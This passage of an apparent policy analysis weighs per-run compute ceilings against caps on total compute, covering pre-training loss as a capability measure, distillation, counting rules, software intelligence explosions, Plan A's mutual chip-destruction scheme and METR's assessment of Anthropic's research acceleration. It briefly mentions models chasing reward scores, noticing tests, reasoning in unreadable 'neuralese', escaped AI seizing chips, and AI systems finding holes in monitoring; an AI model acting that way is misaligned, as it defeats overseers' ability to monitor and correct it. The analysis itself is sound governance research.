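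*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) comes closest to answering this question. It found that an attacker could improve a hacking agent by more than 40% with less than $36 of compute. Repeatedly rewriting the agent's instructions produced some of the best gains and worked better than simply trying again, which suggests that tests based only on repeated attempts underestimate what a determined attacker could do. But the study measured improvement only against the agent's own starting point, so it doesn't show whether a small model can catch up with one trained on a hundred times more compute.

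If the small models in the full experiment stopped improving well below the dangerous level, even with billions of tokens, a per-run ceiling would keep most of its value. If they kept improving slowly until they reached that level, the ceiling would only make a dangerous ability more expensive, and the size of the largest run would matter less than who could afford the inference. The results could easily differ between hacking and biology, and then no single ceiling would suit both.

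## Whether the size of a training run still tells how capable a model is

The largest-run view assumes that models trained with more compute are more capable, because more compute lowers loss and lower loss brings more ability. Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and loss, because they lower loss without extra compute. Reinforcement learning after pre-training weakens the link between loss and ability, because it adds abilities without changing pre-training loss. Training a model on another model's outputs can weaken both links, because the new model gains abilities that took someone else's compute to produce.

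Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model that Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year of Falcon's release. Llama had less than a twentieth of the parameters but was trained on about four times as much text, so by the usual rule of thumb it took about a fifth of the compute.

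In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to argue about the same problem in public, using figures that laboratories normally keep secret.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute loss. You show the model a text, look up the probability it gave to each token that came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average them. Perplexity is e raised to that average, so loss and log-perplexity are the same number. A model with a loss of 0.99 has a perplexity of about 2.7, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Its typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token is 37%. At a loss of 0.76, this rises to 47%.

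OpenAI's models went from the first of these figures to the second between GPT-3.5 and the current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. Jakub Pachocki published the numbers on November 22. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent, because someone who can predict a text well can store it in fewer bits.

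OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He wants laboratories to adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and not to cross one until they can monitor and understand their models well enough.

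Loss has a real advantage over training compute as a yardstick, because a better algorithm shows up in it. It is also available before reinforcement learning begins. A METR employee, speaking personally and quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thought it much better than compute alone for this reason. (METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.)

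On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on the idea by suggesting perplexity as the measure for their rising limits on superintelligence. They called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Pachocki was still pressing for a stopping point on December 7, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

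### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but that using it as a limit has three drawbacks.

His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the figures from his post. The index in the last column is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

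| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare an OpenAI loss with an Anthropic one. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index, a bigger gap than between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

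GPT-4.5 is also evidence against using training compute to measure capability. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that OpenAI scaled up pre-training by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5 and then quietly retired the model, while reinforcement learning on existing models produced o1 and o3. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from what it did after pre-training.

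Industry-wide figures are consistent with this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous writer, argues that this was a speed-up at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had one of about the same size in late 2025. If so, each company's progress may have sped up when it started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Others attribute Anthropic's later speed-up to AI agents helping with research, and the timing alone can't rule that out.

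The table also gives some support to Pachocki's view. All the models above 165 points have much lower losses than their predecessors from the same company, and the unreleased Claude model has the lowest loss and the highest score of the Claude models listed. However, developers improved reinforcement learning over the same period, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from lower loss.

Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. A developer could make loss look worse, without weakening the finished model, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by adding another training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. To lower its score on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or cheat in a way that auditors could more easily catch. The objection applies much less to a limit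 in FLOP, because such tricks don't change how many chips ran or for how long.

His last objection is that limiting only pre-training could make models less safe, because laboratories would train smaller models and put them through more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase its score instead of doing what people want. Kaplan compared four models that went through post-training together. Their misalignment scores in an automated audit fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

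That is thin evidence, as Kaplan admits, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. But lower loss also carries a risk, because OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives people less to monitor. Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve as well. The figures are good evidence that loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, but the claim that capping pre-training would make AI more dangerous is still mostly conjecture.

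A ceiling on pre-training FLOP would create the same incentive to switch to reinforcement learning, but applying the ceiling to the whole run would mostly remove that incentive, because an operation would count the same whether it was used for pre-training or reinforcement learning.

### Better models from smaller runs

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Bigger training runs, better algorithms or both could have caused the acceleration. OpenAI's chart doesn't show training compute, and Raschka would like to see the same plot with FLOP on the horizontal axis. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

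Anthropic has been more open about compute. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, said on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes post-training. Grok 4, released in 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so some Claude models have almost certainly outperformed it with less than a fifth of the compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 had already improved on GPT-4.5 with a smaller final training run.

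*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress. He also said that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25, which he expects to affect his own company more than most others.

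He says "most", however, and the exceptions could be the models that matter here. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, points out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, may well have used more than 10^26. Within one generation, a bigger run probably still gives a better model. Anthropic's most capable released model, Fable 5.2, is built on a larger base than Opus 5.5 and scores two points higher on the index. But comparisons across years and companies have become unreliable.

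Epoch AI tries to separate the effect of compute from that of better software by combining its capability index with estimates of each model's training compute. The draft treaty cited an estimate that efficiency triples each year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains at AI companies.

Kaplan goes further. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if nothing slowed its research. If so, a ceiling at that level would hardly restrain the leading companies. But his view also gives a reason to limit total compute. He considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it.

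### Models that learn from other models

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can be much smaller, and its training skips much of the work of discovering the answers. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow writes that mid-2024 models such as GPT-4o were 4 to 8 times smaller than GPT-4 but performed as well or better. He attributes this partly to synthetic training data, along with higher-quality data late in training and feedback from people and other models.

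A student model trained only to imitate a teacher model seldom becomes much more capable than the teacher. If a per-run ceiling applied to everyone from the start, it would limit the teacher models too, and distillation would mainly make permitted abilities cheaper to develop. But developers could still distill from models that already exceeded the ceiling and from models made in countries outside the agreement.

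Iterated distillation and amplification could get past this limit. The developer first amplifies a model by giving it a lot of extra inference on each problem, so that it finds better answers than it could give immediately. The developer then trains a new model to produce those answers directly. The new model starts from a higher level, and the developer repeats the process with it.

Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Its neural network began by playing at random. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations and found a better move than the network's first guess. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network made the search better, which in turn gave the network better moves to learn from. In the end, the network could play without search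 about as well as an earlier version of AlphaGo that had used search to beat the European champion.

In one three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself, simulating 1,600 continuations per move. At around 200 moves a game, this comes to about 1.6 trillion position evaluations. The network learned from 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 1.4 billion positions. Even if learning from a position takes three times as much compute as evaluating it, playing the games took more than 300 times as much compute as learning from them. A regulator who counted only the operations that adjusted the network would have missed nearly all of the compute used in the run.

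Go suits this method unusually well because the rules determine who has won. Mathematics and programming also have reliable checks, so the method should work well there. On tasks without such checks, the amplified answers may be no better than the originals, and the next model would learn the mistakes.

### Where one run ends

Language-model developers can also spend months running inference to generate training data. Suppose a ceiling allows 10^26 FLOP per training run, and a laboratory uses an older model to write some of the text for a new one. Whether the new model is legal could plausibly depend on whether the regulator counts the compute used to write that text.

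| What the regulator counts | Total so far (FLOP) | Within the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the new model | 5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| + updates in reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| + attempts generated for reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | Yes |
| + text written by the older model | 1.5 × 10^26 | No |
| + training the older model | 2.3 × 10^26 | No |
| + experiments and failed runs | 6 × 10^26 | No |

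If the regulator counts only the first row toward the ceiling, a laboratory that buys allowances can spend them on the other rows and get a better model without exceeding the ceiling. Counting every row makes the ceiling close to a limit on the laboratory's total R&D compute, so the two kinds of policy become nearly the same.

The EU's law counts the compute used to generate synthetic training text, which seems a sensible compromise but leaves some questions open. When a chatbot's conversations with customers later become training data, it is unclear whether the compute used to serve those customers should count toward the new run. If five models learn from the same synthetic text, the regulator could count all the compute used to generate it toward each model, or a fifth toward each. Splitting it would reward a laboratory for training a few small models it didn't need, since each would reduce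 the share counted toward the others.

Developers also keep training models they have already released. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. If each extension counts as a new run, a laboratory can exceed any ceiling by splitting a model's training across several runs. If the compute already spent on a model's parameters still counts when training resumes, the laboratory could distil the old model into a new one, whose count would start from zero unless the regulator included the old model's training.

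A workable rule would probably count all the training that went into a model and the models it was built from, plus any inference done mainly to produce its training data. It would still miss what the laboratory learned from experiments, because a better algorithm can come from a thousand small runs that are each far below the ceiling.

### If an efficient algorithm made modest hardware dangerous

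Both views would have a problem if algorithms became good enough for someone to train a dangerous model on a few hundred chips. A ceiling on large runs wouldn't stop them, and neither would a cap on total compute unless it was extraordinarily low.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, 10^24 FLOP will be enough in a little over four years, or in two years if it falls tenfold a year. About 250 H100-equivalents could do a 10^24 FLOP run in a year.

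The usual reply is that most algorithmic gains have depended on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using tests on small models and earlier research, it could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of that gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. Progress for someone with little hardware has therefore been much slower than the 22,000-fold estimate suggests.

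This is good evidence that a dangerous model won't soon come from a laptop, but weaker evidence that one won't come from a cluster of a few hundred chips. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a new model design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the advantage grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it is about 3.1 times at 10^24, so a developer with a tenth of the compute would still get most of the benefit.

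Davidson thinks the correction for scale is small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. In his illustrative numbers, even a full year's apparent gain of about threefold falls only to 2.5-fold when the new algorithms get no more compute than the old ones. He is writing about whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, but the same reasoning applies to a developer who is only one or two orders of magnitude behind the leaders in compute.

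backslashN thinks Anthropic's figures are bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A, for example, would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and this year's algorithms are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. That is far beyond a few hundred chips, so today's evidence doesn't show that modest hardware is enough to build a frontier model. It does suggest that any fixed limit, on runs or on chips, will protect people for years rather than decades unless regulators keep lowering it.

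The objection is somewhat stronger against a per-run ceiling than against a cap on total compute. Laboratories find better algorithms by running experiments, which a cap on the total could slow down but a per-run ceiling would not affect if each experiment stayed below it. Under either policy, algorithms that had already been published would remain available.

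## Whether a larger stock of chips makes a runaway in AI research faster

AI companies use chips both to train large models and to search for better algorithms, and AI systems now do much of this search. Better algorithms make these systems better at research, which helps them find further improvements. If this feedback loop is strong enough, it could cause a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more chips. A limit on the compute used in each training run might not prevent this, because none of the experiments has to be large.

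Chips enter the loop in two places, because they run the AI researchers and also the experiments that test the researchers' ideas. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* expects AI researchers to outnumber human ones by orders of magnitude soon after AI can do the whole job. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the loop with two equations:

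speed of software progress = θ × A^φ × F(experiment compute, researchers)^λ

researchers = people + A × inference compute ÷ compute per AI researcher

A is the efficiency of the software and θ is a constant. F combines experiments and researchers into one amount of research effort, and doubles if both double. The exponent φ depends on whether ideas get easier or harder to find as software improves. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

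Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, which is how progress could feed on itself. Doubling the number of chips also doubles the number of AI researchers, as well as the number of experiments they can run.

### Davidson's dry tinder

In July 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought applied this reasoning to "AI 2040: Plan A", published by the AI Futures Project (AIFP), the group behind AI 2027. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause software progress in about 2030, on the brink of an explosion, but keep building chips. Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wooden structures for studying the fire. Karnofsky had used the same image for chips that an escaped AI could take over, whereas Davidson is concerned with how fast an explosion would go if the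 deal broke down.

In Plan A's takeoff supplement, compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, then about 1.3-fold to twofold a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) from 2034 to 2040. Davidson rounds this to a hundredfold increase by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He then uses AIFP's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

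| Deal breaks down in | Compute (2030 = 1) | Speed of explosion (2030 = 1) | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 5 × 5 = 25 | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 600 | less than a day |

The figure for 2040 depends heavily on the growth rate after 2034. Davidson used the middle of the range for that rate. The bottom of the range gives a speed-up of about 240, and the top gives about 1,600.

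The fivefold estimate matters even more. It comes from AIFP, whose model of AI progress is in the takeoff supplement, and Davidson uses it without deriving it. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, once AI does nearly all the research, ten times the chips means ten times the research effort. Progress is then 10^λ times as fast, where λ reflects how well research can be done in parallel. A fivefold speedup requires a λ of about 0.7, so the estimate amounts to a guess about λ. Davidson's calculation also assumes that λ stays the same across four orders of magnitude. There is no data on whether research would speed up that much, because nobody has seen it speed up by anything close.

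There is good reason to doubt the last row of the table, because some steps in research have to wait for others no matter how many chips are available. For example, each update in a training run starts from the result of the previous one, so using ten thousand times as many chips can't shorten a three-week run to minutes. If researchers need to see how one model turns out before they design the next, a year of progress would probably take much longer than a day. The hundredfold case is easier to believe, and an explosion that took two weeks, or even two months, would still leave governments very little time to react.

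How much the extra speed matters also depends on how dangerous AI would be without Plan A. Davidson points out that if an explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a hundredfold increase in its speed can't make things much worse. He worries more about a world in which the risk of extinction was only 10% and a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, because the chips built under the plan could make one possible.

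### The total and one project's share

Davidson also worries that more projects would become able to carry out a dangerously fast explosion during the 2030s, as more companies and countries got enough compute. By 2040, on his figures, anyone with one ten-thousandth of the world's chips would have as much computing power as the whole world had in 2030. They would also have algorithms to run on it, because Plan A makes companies publish their discoveries, including those that the countries in the deal then ban as too dangerous.

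Davidson calculates the speed of an explosion from total compute, which a sale of allowances doesn't change. Taken at face value, his argument gives a regulator reason to worry that trading will change how many projects could start an explosion, but not that it will make one faster.

Total compute sets the speed of a runaway only if one research effort can use most of it. That could happen if a government seized every data centre in the country after a deal collapsed, or if laboratories shared their results so freely that they were in effect one project. Otherwise, the runaway happens inside one company, and its speed depends on that company's chips. By AIFP's rule, a firm that bought enough compute to go from 10 units to 40 could go through a runaway about 2.6 times as fast, even though the total had not changed. For a regulator who reviews sales, a runaway inside one company is the more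 likely case.

For now, a leading laboratory can increase its compute faster than the world's total grows by taking a larger share. Epoch AI notes that this may stop within a few years if the top laboratories come to hold much more of the world's compute. Their growth would then depend more closely on world chip production. Limits on buying would therefore restrain the leaders most in the next few years, and a cap on total compute would restrain them more later.

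### Mutually assured compute destruction

AIFP's answer to this problem is to let each side destroy the other's chips. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an earlier proposal to deter countries from racing for dominance in AI by leaving their projects open to sabotage. If the threat worked, a large stock of chips would be much less dangerous, because any country that used it for an intelligence explosion would lose it.

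Davidson gives three reasons why bombing might not stop a cheating country. The victim might not notice in time, since even a few days' delay could be too long if an intelligence explosion takes days. The cheating country could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before it was bombed. It could also have millions of AI systems looking for holes in the monitoring.

Destroying the chips might take too long, because a power that cheated could have disabled the shutdown mechanism and have troops ready to fly in and defend its data centres. The arrangement gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within America's reach and others within China's, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy those within China's reach.

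Davidson worries most that the victim might not want to destroy the cheat's data centres. Fear of retaliation, which deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, would here discourage the victim from enforcing the deal. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its own and race. Destroying them would leave China further behind the United States, since each country may keep some chips in protected storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal. China would go from about half as much compute as the United States to about a tenth. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, and it would lose its own in return.

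Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could make the decision, bombing data centres without human approval when they detected a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but it would be odd for a plan for keeping AI under control to depend on giving AI this power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related criticism that Plan A describes this stalemate in detail but has almost no procedures for making decisions.

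Some people answer Davidson without relying on the threat, by arguing that the speed of an explosion matters less than how much people know about aligning AI when it starts. Ten more years of research should help, so a fast explosion in 2040 could be safer than a slow one in 2030. The people and AI systems involved might also choose to go slower than the chips allow. This is a fair point if governments plan the explosion together, but it is much weaker if the deal breaks down, because a country that has just cheated, or thinks its rival has, will be in a hurry.

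### Freezing hardware first

Plan A lets compute grow partly because AI that improves through compute is probably easier to align than AI that improves through software. Developers with plenty of chips can get high ability from very large models that write out their reasoning in readable text. If they had fewer chips, they would be more tempted to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. Davidson accepts that this is a big advantage.

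Davidson's alternative is to ban the construction of new data centres and chip factories, then let software improve slowly. Developers would start with less capable systems that were easy to align, and use them to work out how to align neuralese. If this proved too hard, governments could build more chips. Switching from many chips to few would mean destroying data centres and factories worth enormous sums, which hardly anyone would agree to. Davidson isn't sure which route is safer, but he thinks the ban being easier to reverse is a reason to start with it.

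A hardware freeze is vulnerable to hidden clusters. Software leaks more easily than chips do, so someone with a hidden cluster could steal each improvement as it came out. The cluster would also give its owner a bigger advantage if everyone else had few chips. Davidson would reduce the danger with better security, algorithms that only work well at large scale, and software designed to run badly on anyone else's hardware.

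The freeze would cap total compute at whatever the world had on the day it began. But Davidson's objections to Plan A aren't all about the total. He also fears that the plan would help China win a race if the deal failed, by letting it nearly catch up in compute and fully catch up in algorithms. That worry is about each country's share of compute, so a freeze that allowed chips to move between countries would not remove it.

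### Whether chips or researchers hold research back

If AI suddenly supplied a million extra researchers, they might have to wait for chips to test their ideas. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, AI 2027 responds to this objection by arguing that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, but sceptics reply that finding those efficiencies also takes compute.

Economists put the question in terms of the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and clever people or AI systems can make up for a lack of chips by choosing experiments better. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers are soon of little use without extra chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires

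- φ + λ > 1 if researchers and compute are substitutes, which they think is possible;
- φ > 1 if they are complements, which they think is unlikely, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

More chips speed up AI research whether compute and research labor are complements or substitutes, but a cap on total compute does more if they are complements. The cap could then prevent an intelligence explosion altogether, and a hundredfold increase in chips would remove that obstacle. If compute and labor are substitutes, an explosion could still happen under the cap, but more slowly. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulated this second case, with compute held constant. It found a 57% chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year and an 18% chance of fitting in at least ten, though Forethought warns readers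 not to trust the exact numbers.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the best models. The relevant quantity is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run. Frontier runs had grown so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. With this assumption, σ was −0.10, statistically no different from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

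So the answer changed completely with one assumption. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, which is too few to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This made the number of frontier experiments constant, and they admit that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

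Under the second version, a per-run ceiling without a cap on total compute might speed up the search for better algorithms. The ceiling would stop frontier runs from growing, but if the stock of chips kept growing, a company could run more near-frontier experiments every year. This would matter less if the ceiling were so low that discoveries made under it were useless for larger models, but nobody could rely on that.

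Recent work by economists has not settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. Its central estimates for three areas of AI research are that software efficiency doubles between 1.2 and 1.9 times when research effort doubles. Any value above 1 is enough for an explosion if compute is not a bottleneck. But the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier runs, and it is unclear whether they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI replaces human researchers, but it deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a cap.

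In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or training compute only if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% a point since coding agents arrived. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 9.5 points above Fable 5 on the company's own version of the index. Compounded over a rise of that size, a gain of 9% a point would make research 2.3 times as productive, and a gain of 15% would make it 3.8 times as productive.

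By this estimate the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. They also list several shortages that could weaken it, including too few chips for experiments, for running AI researchers or for training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives another reason for caution, since much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. If so, equations about testing algorithms leave out part of what laboratories do.

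### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a leading laboratory comes from METR, an evaluation group that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

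Scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index rose an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

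METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check it. The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

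METR's finding on training compute fits the total-compute view better than the largest-run view, since it means that progress sped up without an unusual increase in the compute used for training. It leaves open how much of the credit belongs to chips used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

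software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

If AI makes labour K times as productive and the company also multiplies its R&D compute by K, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to the extra compute. Tadepalli concludes that limits on R&D compute would be effective.

Anthropic had more compute, but some of it served customers, and some of the rest would have been needed to keep research at its old pace as ideas got harder to find. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic could easily get the research chips it wanted. If chips were scarce or expensive, it would have added fewer of them, and more of the speedup would be due to AI.

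Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning to estimate how much AI must be helping. Algorithms are only one source of capability, so doubling the overall pace of progress requires finding better algorithms two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally, and experiments don't speed up, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner. An earlier note by METR (2026) gives a much lower figure, about 3.5 times, for doubling the overall pace of R&D.

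Cotra's figure of ten roughly matches the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff have informally reported. The match is weak support because she got her number by assuming that compute limits research, and because staff estimates vary a lot. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median answer was about fourfold. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code by the second quarter, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain.

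METR's failure to find a bottleneck doesn't show that a cap would make no difference, because Anthropic was free to buy and rent chips. A company that keeps adding chips may never run short of them, so we can't tell from its record how it would cope if it had to stop.

### What would settle it

Laboratories have much of the information that outsiders lack. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide R&D spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Comparing figures for R&D compute from before and after October 2025 would test Tadepalli's explanation directly.

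An experiment inside one laboratory would give better evidence about whether caps would work. Managers could give similar research teams the same AI agents but different amounts of compute for experiments, then compare their discoveries after a few months. If a team with a tenth of the chips did almost as well, a shortage of compute would be unlikely to stop a runaway. If it fell far behind no matter how many agents it had, a cap on total compute or a limit on how much one laboratory buys could be very effective. The managers would also have to test the discoveries on large models, because the team with fewer chips might find only improvements that work on small ones.

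## How quickly frontier abilities spread to smaller holders of compute

The largest training run determines when a dangerous ability first exists. But if smaller developers can match that run a few months later, limiting its size mostly delays the risk. After that, the risk depends on how many people can get the ability and how much they can do with it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

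*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect is that training a model to a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model each year. Both ideas come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to data instead of compute.

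Pilz and his co-authors imagine three developers with large, medium and small budgets. As efficiency improves, the one with the large budget is the first to reach some ability X. By the time the medium one reaches it, the leader has a much better model. The leader therefore discovers new abilities, including dangerous ones, before anyone else, and others follow as costs fall.

If developers have equally good algorithms and fixed budgets, the delay is

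years behind = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency).

With a threefold gain each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about two years behind, and one with a hundredth is about four years behind. With a tenfold gain, they are one and two years behind.

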